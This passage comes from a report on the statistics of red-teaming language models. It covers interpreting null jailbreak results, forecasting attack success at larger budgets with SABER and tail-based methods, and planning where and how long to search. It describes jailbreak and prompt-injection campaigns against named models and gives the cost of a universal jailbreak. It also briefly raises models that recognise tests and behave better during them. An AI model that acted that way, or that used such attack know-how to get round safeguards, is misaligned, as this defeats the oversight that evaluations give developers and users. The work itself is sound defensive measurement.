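Each independent trial multiplies the odds again, so overcounting trials can make a null result look far stronger than it is. An expert who sends 100 prompts and bases each on the last reply has run one trial, not 100. Kaur counts a repeat as a separate trial only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier runs.

Even that may be too generous. In Kaur's example, five failed campaigns, each with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, cut the odds that a model is risky by a factor of $9^5$, or about 59,000. This assumes that a risky model has a 90% chance of breaking in each campaign, regardless of the earlier results. Suppose instead that 90% of risky models always break under this method and 10% never do, while 10% of safe models always break and 90% never do. All five campaigns then have the same result, so together they cut the odds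 only ninefold. The actual reduction from repeated campaigns with one method is probably between these two figures.

Attacks that need several steps raise another problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps to carry out a dangerous task. Testers try each step ten times from a prepared starting point, and all 40 attempts fail. If each attempt had an 8.8% chance of success, all 40 would still fail 2.5% of the time, so the testers can't rule out that success rate with 97.5% confidence.

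How dangerous such an agent would be depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance stays below 1% for only up to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check. The same arithmetic would apply to a prompt attack that has to get past several safeguards in turn.

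Fixed prompts aren't always independent either. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. If each family has $m$ prompts and the correlation between outcomes within a family is $\rho$, survey statisticians divide the sample size by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With families of ten and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, this correction divides 520 prompts by 1.9, leaving the equivalent of 274. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate and lowers the bound to 0.82%. If the prompts in each family always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 52 trials and the bound would be 5.6%. A team can't estimate $\rho$ from a null result because it has no successes to compare, so it needs an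 estimate from a weaker model or a cautious guess.

Several replies to one prompt form a cluster too. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic drew five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate from the card what share of prompts can produce a harmful reply (0.3% to 3.1%), but not how often a user who sent one of those prompts would receive one.

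### From the benchmark to real use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for prompts from the same source as those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real messages. An embedding model gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055.

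AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, so it naturally differs from everyday use, and a clean run on it can't bound how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Comparing the benchmarks with LMSYS-Chat-1M also doesn't show whether they resemble what attackers send, because LMSYS-Chat-1M is mostly ordinary use. Kaur considers a large public collection of real attack traffic a higher priority than bigger benchmarks.

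### Limits of the analysis

Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and that the rule behind it dates from 1983, but neither is a reason to avoid using it. A bigger weakness is that the table assumes harm rates. A developer who knew that a harm occurred once in 100 prompts could read the right sample size from the table, but the rate is usually what the developer is trying to find out. The values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ are also illustrative, and Kaur took none of them from a real attack method.

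Kaur's limit on what benchmarks can show assumes independent trials, where finding a harm half as common takes twice as many prompts. A search that learns from its failures might need far fewer. Kaur says the most important open question for the analysis is how the success of such a search grows with its budget.

### Neither worthless nor a certificate

Some researchers give null results very little weight. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on an AI system's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything it can do. On this view, a failed test alone isn't strong evidence that the system lacks an ability.

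The sceptics' argument is right about a null result with no supporting measurements. But if known-solution tests show that a team's campaign finds 95% of comparable attacks, a null result cuts the odds that such an attack exists by a factor of 20. The sceptics' argument applies again when the team fears an attack unlike any it can test for. It also applies if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, because a detection rate measured on another model would then be too high.

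*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect. This makes sense when the test is easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. This reasoning doesn't apply to a failed search for prompt attacks, because one attack can work even though thousands of others fail. The report also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't currently act as a "certification" of safety.

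A large sample of attacks can miss a weakness if it leaves out the kind of attack that exploits it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent Claude Fable 5 nearly 47,000 prompts that disguised harmful requests with fixed templates, such as ciphers and role play. Only 17 succeeded, or 0.04%. At that rate, 520 attempts drawn at random would all fail 83% of the time, and the resulting upper bound of 0.57% would be correct for these templates. But when an attacker model rewrote its prompts in response to the replies, it succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests, or 5%. More template prompts would have narrowed the estimate for templates without revealing this weakness.

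The result also shows why a report must define what it counts as an attack. Fable 5 is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Both findings can be true because an attacker may need a different prompt for each request. A similar distinction came up in June 2026, when a jailbreak of an Anthropic model triggered a response from the US government. Willison (2026) noted in a blog post that Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially "narrow" and continued to claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos.

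### What to report

Many developers don't publish enough for readers to do these calculations. Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations with automated judges typically leave out confidence intervals.

The number of replies per prompt is easy to report and can change the result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict on 20 replies for about 7.5% of prompts.

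The fields below combine the most useful parts of Kaur's template with the results of known-solution tests. The entries describe an imaginary team that ran one adaptive campaign and a separate benchmark of 520 fixed prompts.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What counts as an attack | A reply that gives usable help with any of 50 listed requests |
| Space and attacker | English text of up to 2,000 tokens; no access to the model's weights |
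| Attack method and budget | Version, settings, number and length of runs, stopping rule |
| Standard set before testing | The campaign must be able to cut the odds at least fivefold |
| Trials | 1 adaptive campaign; 520 fixed prompts in 52 families |
| Successes | 0 in the campaign; 0 on the fixed prompts |
| Replies per prompt | 1 for the fixed prompts; up to 5 in the campaign |
| Correlation within families | 0.1, measured on a less protected model |
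| Judge errors | Missed 4 of 100 successes and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 failures, checked by people |
| Detection rate | 18 of 20 known attacks (95% interval 68% to 99%); both misses used role play |
| Control with no possible attack | 0 successes in 5 campaigns against an exact output filter |
| Probability that an attack exists | 0.90 before and 0.55 after; 0.1 to 0.74 across the interval for the detection rate |
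| Upper limit on the failure rate | 0.86% of prompts from the benchmark's source, corrected for families and judge misses |
| Not tested | Images, other languages, long conversations |
| Claim | The campaign would probably have found an attack like the known ones, but the chance that one exists is still about even |

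## Predicting success at budgets larger than the one tested

An attacker may have a far larger budget than the campaign that tested the model. The AI security company Gray Swan runs its own tests on each new model and publishes the results. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a 1.4% "chance of a break within one attempt" for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons.

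If every attempt independently had a 1.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.014)^{100}\approx 0.76.$$

This assumes that every request is equally easy to break. Suppose instead that attempts succeed 2.8% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 1.4%, but 100 attempts at each request would break only 47% of all requests. If 1.4% of requests broke every time and the rest never did, 100 attempts at each would break no more requests than one attempt at each.

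Differences between requests can only lower the result. If a request breaks with probability $\theta$ on each attempt, it survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. This curve bends upwards, so its average over all requests is at least as high as its value at the average $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\theta)^N\bigr]\;\ge\;\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[\theta]\bigr)^N.$$

The 76% is therefore an upper limit on the share of requests for which at least one of 100 attempts of the same kind would succeed. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from the replies or uses a better method.

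The true figure can be far below the limit. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. Equal chances would have given 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With equal chances, eight attempts would have been enough to reach the higher rate.

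### What counts as an attempt

Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests mix single-turn attacks (one message) with multi-turn attacks (conversations), so 100 attempts could involve many more than 100 messages.

Even Gray Swan's own figures use different units. In its public competitions, Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, and reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. For an earlier challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, it divided breaks by chats. One Claude model broke in 1,613 of 110,089 chats, or 1.47%. If those chats had averaged ten messages, the rate would have been about 0.15% per message.

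Giving the attacker more turns can also change the chance of success. Cisco tested 15 commercial models in 2026 and found success rates from 2% to 65% for single-turn attacks and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn ones. A team extrapolating to a larger budget has to use the same unit for the measurement and the forecast.

Success depends on the attacker as well as the request. The 5.7 million messages came from 4,508 people. If each message had a 2.8% chance of success regardless of who sent it, anyone who sent 100 messages would have about a 94% chance of breaking a model at least once. Only 1,179 people (26%) ever did. Many of the others probably sent just a few messages, but some participants were probably also much better at breaking models.

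### A power law for the requests that remain

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced a method called SABER that allows for differences between requests. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success $\theta$ per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with density proportional to

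$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how many requests are very hard to break. The smaller it is, the more requests have a chance close to zero. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts. When $N$ is large, that share is approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

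where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ doesn't depend on $N$.

The power law comes from the hardest requests. After 1,000 attempts, nearly every request with a per-attempt chance of breaking well above 1 in 1,000 has broken, so most of those left have a chance of about 1 in 1,000 or less. The share of a Beta distribution below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^{\alpha}$, so setting $x=1/N$ shows that the share of requests surviving $N$ attempts falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Any single request's chance of surviving falls exponentially with $N$, but the average falls much more slowly because the remaining requests are increasingly hard.

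A team that has already measured the success rate at $n$ attempts can skip the constant. If $U(n)$ is the share still unbroken at $n$ attempts, then

$$U(N)\approx U(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 100 attempts per request break 60% of requests, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the unbroken share, from 40% to 20% at 1,000 attempts and 10% at 10,000. About 90% of requests would have broken by then. Small errors in $\alpha$ make a large difference to long forecasts:

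| $\alpha$ | Broken at 1,000 attempts | Broken at 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed to break 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 84% | 3.3 million |
| 0.3 | 80% | 90% | 102,000 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 94% | 18,000 |

Success grows faster when $\alpha$ is larger. Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but their formula agrees with the table.

To estimate $\alpha$, a tester makes $n$ attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable. An overall rate such as Gray Swan's 1.4% isn't enough, because ten successes on one request and one success on each of ten requests give the same rate but very different forecasts.

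The power law itself is older than SABER. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues sampled many random alterations of each request and found that the success rate $A(N)$ roughly followed

$$-\ln A(N)\approx aN^{-b}.$$

When $A(N)$ is near 1, $-\ln A(N)$ nearly equals the unbroken share, so the two laws agree and $b$ corresponds to $\alpha$. The laws differ at low success rates. Hughes and colleagues fitted their law to the overall success curve, while Feng and colleagues derive theirs from how the chance of success varies between requests.

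### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. They did this for 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using each of the 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. One method randomly changed letters and capitals, another used a trained model to write suffixes, and the third used a reasoning model to rewrite the request.

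The paper's baseline used each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It therefore predicted no success at any budget for a request that had failed in all 100 attempts, and it tended to predict too little success overall. Its average error was 12.04 percentage points, compared with 1.66 for SABER. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the results for the 12 combinations average 1.66.

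This average makes the task look easier than it was, because the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97% in six of the 12 combinations, which left little room for error. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 percentage points for SABER and 17.3 for the baseline. SABER's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. It underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations, and underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates.

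SABER's predictions stayed fairly accurate with less data. The average error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request instead of 100, and 1.3 points with 200. In a test with 40 requests instead of 159, the error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

The experiments also show why testers shouldn't rank attack methods by their success rate at one attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, random letter changes did worse than the trained suffix writer at one attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the letter changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffix writer on 75%.

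None of this tests SABER on a model that resists well, because the lowest true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 72%. The main test also extrapolated only tenfold. Feng and colleagues also predicted how many attempts it would take to break 95% of requests in three cases. They estimated 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. But they had already made 200 attempts per request, so these forecasts extrapolated less than 2.5-fold.

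False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and all 1,000 attempts at a request actually fail, there is still a 63% chance that the judge will report at least one success. SABER predicts the judge's verdicts, so its forecast can be accurate even when those verdicts are wrong about the model. A team should therefore recheck the first success on each request before fitting the curve.

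### Some requests may never break

In SABER's formula, the share of unbroken requests approaches zero as attempts increase, because the Beta distribution it uses gives every request some chance of breaking.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much this choice matters. Suppose each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the test cases and no chance on the other 37%. One attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 34% and 100 attempts 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. A Beta distribution that matches the rates at one and 100 attempts predicts a success rate of only about 27% at ten.

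At 1,000 attempts, the Beta distribution predicts a success rate of about 84%, while the two-group model predicts 63% no matter how long the attacker continues. We can't tell from three numbers which prediction is more accurate, and the remaining 37% of cases might have chances of success too small to show up in 100 attempts. But a developer who relied on the two-group model would think that more than a third of the cases were safe from this attack, although the Beta distribution predicts that most of those cases would break.

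### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

SABER needs some successful attempts to fit its model. If every attempt failed, moving the estimated chances of success closer to zero can always improve the fit, so it never settles on a value of $\alpha$. SABER therefore can't make a forecast from a null result, which is where one would be most useful.

A model may refuse a request every time a tester sends it and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to write it. Each failed prompt then has its own probability instead of a success rate of zero.

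Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such numbers to predict the worst cases in a much larger set of prompts. While SABER forecasts more attempts at the same requests, their method forecasts more prompts from the same source. They call the chance that a prompt produces the target behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$, and give each prompt a score of

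$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

A higher score means a higher probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls exponentially once $\psi$ is high enough. The logarithm of that share then falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

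$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-c},$$

where $C$ and $c$ come from the fit.

For example, suppose the top one in 100 prompts have a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top one in 1,000 at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the law holds, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The top one in 10,000 prompts would have a probability of at least $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and the top one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one reply each, would probably show no failures, even though the same source would contain prompts that cause a failure about once in 60 tries.

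In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they measured the probability that two Claude models and their two base models would give one specified harmful answer about the substance. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer if the model replied once to each of up to 500,000 prompts. They simulated these replies by reusing some of the 100,000 prompts.

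They compared their tail method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors, so a factor of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the prompts | 50 | 250 |
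| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |

The tail method is clearly better, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. If the forecast for the worst prompt were 1 in 10,000, an error of that size would mean the true probability was either 1 in 200 or 1 in 500,000. Some errors were also much larger than the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the average to reach 50, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large rarely put a forecast off by more than a few percentage points.

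The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the tail method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The second row comes from a less realistic test. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one key word after the model had already begun the harmful answer, so an attacker would have to write the start of the model's reply to get that probability. For multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where this problem doesn't arise, the corresponding error was a factor of about 11.

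The forecasts can also help a red team choose between attackers. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues used small samples to predict whether a cheap model writing many prompts would find a higher elicitation probability than an expensive model writing fewer. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time. The advantage is modest, but the samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts cost little compared with the full search.

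### Who can use the tail method

Developers can read their models' output probabilities, but outside testers often can't. The calculation is also harder for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the chance of a given answer depends on that reasoning and a tester would have to average over many samples of it. If a separate filter checks the replies, the model's own probabilities will overstate how often a harmful reply reaches the user.

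Checking for a single specified answer also misses replies that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore tried a version that doesn't need output probabilities. They sent each prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times and counted how many replies contained a key word. In 75% of cases, this version correctly predicted whether the highest probability in the larger set would exceed one half.

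However, this method needs 100,000 replies to test 1,000 prompts. It also has the same problem as SABER, because a tester who sees only refusals cannot fit a line. With 100 replies per prompt, the lowest success rate above zero that a tester can observe is 1%. When fewer than ten prompts for a substance produced any success, Jones and colleagues had to draw 500 replies per prompt.

An outside team whose attempts have all failed has little to extrapolate from. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public test in which more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret file. None succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the chance that another email from the same crowd succeeds below about 0.05%. But they weren't independent, at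 least at first. The assistant read emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. Around the 500th email, the assistant also noted in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise.

### When the attacks change

Even 6,000 independent failures would have predicted little about other settings. In tests reported by VentureBeat, attackers broke the same Claude model within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, but never in 200 attempts when it worked in a restricted coding environment. Willison comments that the 6,000 failures in Irarrázaval's test don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

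SABER and the tail method both assume that a larger budget is used for more of the same attacks, so neither can predict the effect of a new technique. In Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5, fixed templates hardly ever worked, and a curve fitted to those results could not have predicted how much better an attacker that rewrote its prompts would do. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt, but they did not test their method on a changed set of prompts.

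A search that learns from its failures breaks the assumption even if nobody invents anything new, because its later attempts are better than its earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that began to improve only midway through training, so anyone forecasting from the first half would have predicted continued failure.

A team can still use SABER with an adaptive attack if it counts each complete run as one attempt. It might make 20 independent runs on each of 100 requests, count the successful runs per request, and fit $\alpha$ to those counts. It could then predict the results of 200 runs of the same length per request, but not the results of longer runs.

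The team can check such a forecast by fitting the curve to only part of its data, such as the first 20 of 200 runs per request, and comparing the prediction with the success rate after all 200. A similar check on Claude Opus 4.5 would have caught a large error. A Beta distribution that matches the success rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%.

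## Setting the budget and deciding when to stop

A red team can set its budget from what attackers are likely to do. Suppose attackers will make $M$ attempts in total, each with the same small chance $h$ of success. They will succeed $hM$ times on average, so to keep that average below one, $h$ has to be below $1/M$. By the rule of three, $n$ independent attempts without a success put $h$ below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The team therefore needs

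$$n \approx 3M$$

clean attempts. If attackers will make 100,000 attempts, the team needs 300,000, which would cost $30,000 at ten cents each.

An average of one success is still a lot if one is enough to do the damage, because at the limit attackers have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to below 5%, the team needs about $58M$ clean attempts, or 5.8 million in this example.

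If each of a team's attempts is $g$ times as likely to succeed as one of the attackers', the team needs only $3M/g$ attempts. In tests that Timm and colleagues ran for FAR.AI, 6.3% of random combinations of known techniques were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose, so $g$ was about 12. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro it was about 26. With $g=12$, the team needs 25,000 attempts instead of 300,000. But these ratios compare an expert with an attacker who picks at random, and some real attackers are experts too. A team also can't measure $g$ on a model that neither search has broken, so it has to use a value from a weaker model and should pick a low one.

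A method's success rate against safe models still matters here. In an example from Kaur, one campaign breaks 90% of risky models and 85% of safe ones, while another breaks 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. Five independent failures of the first campaign are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the second.

For a popular model, $3M$ clean attempts may be too many to run. Gray Swan's competitions alone drew 5.7 million messages, which would require 17 million clean attempts. The developer can try to reduce $M$ instead. OpenAI may review, further restrict or ban accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If such measures cut attempts tenfold, the testing needed also falls tenfold, unless the attackers return with new accounts.

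### Spending while the next run is worth its cost

The other way to set a budget starts from the value of finding an attack. The team continues as long as

$$p\,r\,L > c,$$

where $p$ is the current probability that an attack exists, $r$ is the chance that the next run finds it if it does, $L$ is the loss averted by finding it, and $c$ is the cost of the run.

Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5, $r$ is 2%, $L$ is $1,000,000 and a run costs $200. The next run is worth its cost while $p$ is above 1%. Each failure multiplies the odds that an attack exists by 0.98, so $p$ falls below 1% after 228 failures. The team then stops, having spent $45,600. Its average spending is lower, about $27,800, because it stops sooner if it finds an attack.

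The stopping point depends little on the stakes because $p$ falls exponentially with the number of runs. If the loss averted were $10 million, the team would stop after 342 runs, only 114 more. Raising the starting probability from 0.5 to 0.9 has a similar effect, giving 337 runs.

$L$ should include only the harm that finding the attack would prevent. If an attack would do $10 million of damage, attackers have a 20% chance of discovering it, and a fix would work half the time, then $L$ is $1 million. The four criteria that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes for scoring jailbreaks could help with such estimates. The size of the harm depends on how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools and how many tasks it works for. The chance that someone uses it depends on how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easy it is to obtain.

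A jailbreak can also have consequences for the developer that far outweigh its direct harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, which suggests that the direct harm was small. But the US government imposed export controls in response to the report, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from 12 June to 1 July.

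The rule accounts for only the next run, so it can end a search too early when the search improves with time, as Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker did. In that case, a team should treat the whole training as one run and compare its full cost with its chance of success.

### When the success rate is a guess

Few teams know $r$ exactly. The table varies what the team believes about $r$, with an average of 2% in every row, and keeps the other numbers from the example.

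| Belief about $r$ | Runs before stopping | Cost | Chance that an attack exists at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 228 | $45,600 | 1% |
| Either 4% or zero, equally likely | 103 | $20,600 | 34% |
| Spread over a range, with low values most likely | 422 | $84,400 | 9% |

In the middle row, the team stops early because, after repeated failures, it is nearly convinced that the method doesn't work. It has learned much less about the model, and there is still a 34% chance that an attack exists. The team should stop using the method but not declare the search finished.

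The last row uses a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49. After $k$ failures, the estimate of $r$ (assuming an attack exists) is $1/(50+k)$, so it falls from 2% to 0.36% after 228 runs. At that point the chance that an attack exists is still 15%. Another run is still worth $200 because it has a small chance of averting a $1 million loss. Uncertainty about the method can therefore lower or raise the right budget, but either way it leaves more doubt about the model.

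It also makes switching methods attractive. Suppose the first method has either a 4% chance of finding an attack on each run or no chance at all. If an attack exists, 25 failures lower the chance that this method works from 50% to 26%. A second method that the team doubts equally, but for unrelated reasons, still has a 50% chance of working. The next run is worth about $8,100 with the second method and $4,300 with the first, so switching is worthwhile even for a single run if the second method costs less than $3,800 to set up.

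### Where to search next

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed a theory of how to divide search effort while working on submarine hunting for the US Navy during the Second World War. Lawrence Stone later extended it in *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975). In its simplest form, one object lies in one of several boxes. Box $i$ holds it with probability $p_i$, a look in that box finds it with probability $r_i$ if it is there, and a look costs $c_i$. To keep the expected cost of finding the object as low as possible, the searcher always looks next in the box with the highest

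$$\frac{p_i\,r_i}{c_i},$$

then lowers that box's probability if the look fails.

A red team could treat three sets of attacks as boxes, with made-up numbers:

| Where the attack might be | Probability | Chance that a run finds it | Cost of a run | Starting rate of success per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of known attacks | 20% | 1% | $20 | 10% |
| Token suffixes | 50% | 2% | $200 | 5% |
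| New attacks in ordinary language | 30% | 5% | $400 | 3.75% |

The search starts with the known attacks, even though they are the least likely place to find a successful attack and a run there has the lowest chance of success. After 69 failed runs, costing $1,380, the suffix search becomes slightly more promising.

Such a search can look in the wrong place if its assumed detection rates are wrong. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons near the aircraft's last known position and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues later allowed for the possibility that both beacons had failed, so they still gave that area a high probability of containing the wreck. In 2011 a new search found it there within about a week.

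Attack methods differ from separate boxes in that several attacks may exist at once and two methods may be able to find the same ones. When they can, one method's failure also lowers the probability that the other will succeed. Suppose a known-solution test has 20 cases and three methods that cost the same. Method A solves 12 cases, B solves 11 and C solves 6. If A also solves ten of B's cases but one of C's, adding B to A raises the total from 12 to 13, while adding C raises it to 17. After a long failure with A, the team should try C next. To use the formula, the team has to replace $r_i$ with the chance of finding attacks that the earlier methods would have missed.

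In FAR.AI's results, the expert and random searches overlapped. The expert's combinations broke Grok and Gemini far more often than random ones did, but mostly in the same places. Across the ten pairs of model and subject area, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. Both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, so failure with one is a reason to expect less from the other.

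### Known attacks come first

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported how little effort a known attack can take. In May 2026 they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that refused every harmful request they sent without an attack. A jailbreak already published on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time, so a team that had started with those would have spent more time learning the same thing.

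Old attacks still work on some better-defended models too. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives counts from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already had, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short, so the last count might have risen with more time. But SC Media reports that when an outside partner of Anthropic tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5, the model did not comply with any single-message request for help with cyberattacks. The results may differ because the testers used different attacks or asked for different things.

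A developer may have blocked the exact text of a known attack without fixing the underlying weakness, so replaying that text isn't enough. Timm and colleagues expected this and rewrote most of the public attacks they used. A team should likewise rewrite any known attack that fails before starting resource-intensive searches.

### The price of a reliable break

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives a price for breaking a model. Timm and colleagues limited the search by number of attacks, not by money, to 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert ones per model. They tested each combination on 8 requests in each of five subject areas and kept it for an area if it worked on at least 4. It then had to work on half of 24 further requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area. A model "held" if no combination passed the last stage in any area.

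Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. For the other two models, the headline price per universal jailbreak was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each price by that number gives a total random search cost of only about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

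An attacker needs just one jailbreak, and it is harder to find one group of near-identical jailbreaks than the same number scattered across the space. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

$$\text{price per query}\times\text{queries per candidate}\times\text{candidates per success}\times\text{redundancy}.$$

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations share only the techniques that every candidate uses, and it grows as they share more. The estimate also includes the cost of the 103 queries needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. By this method, Grok costs $102 to $206 to break and Gemini costs $307 to $581, depending on the area. Neither broke in biology. The price depends heavily on the method used to estimate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price of breaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24, while the second estimate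 is $206.

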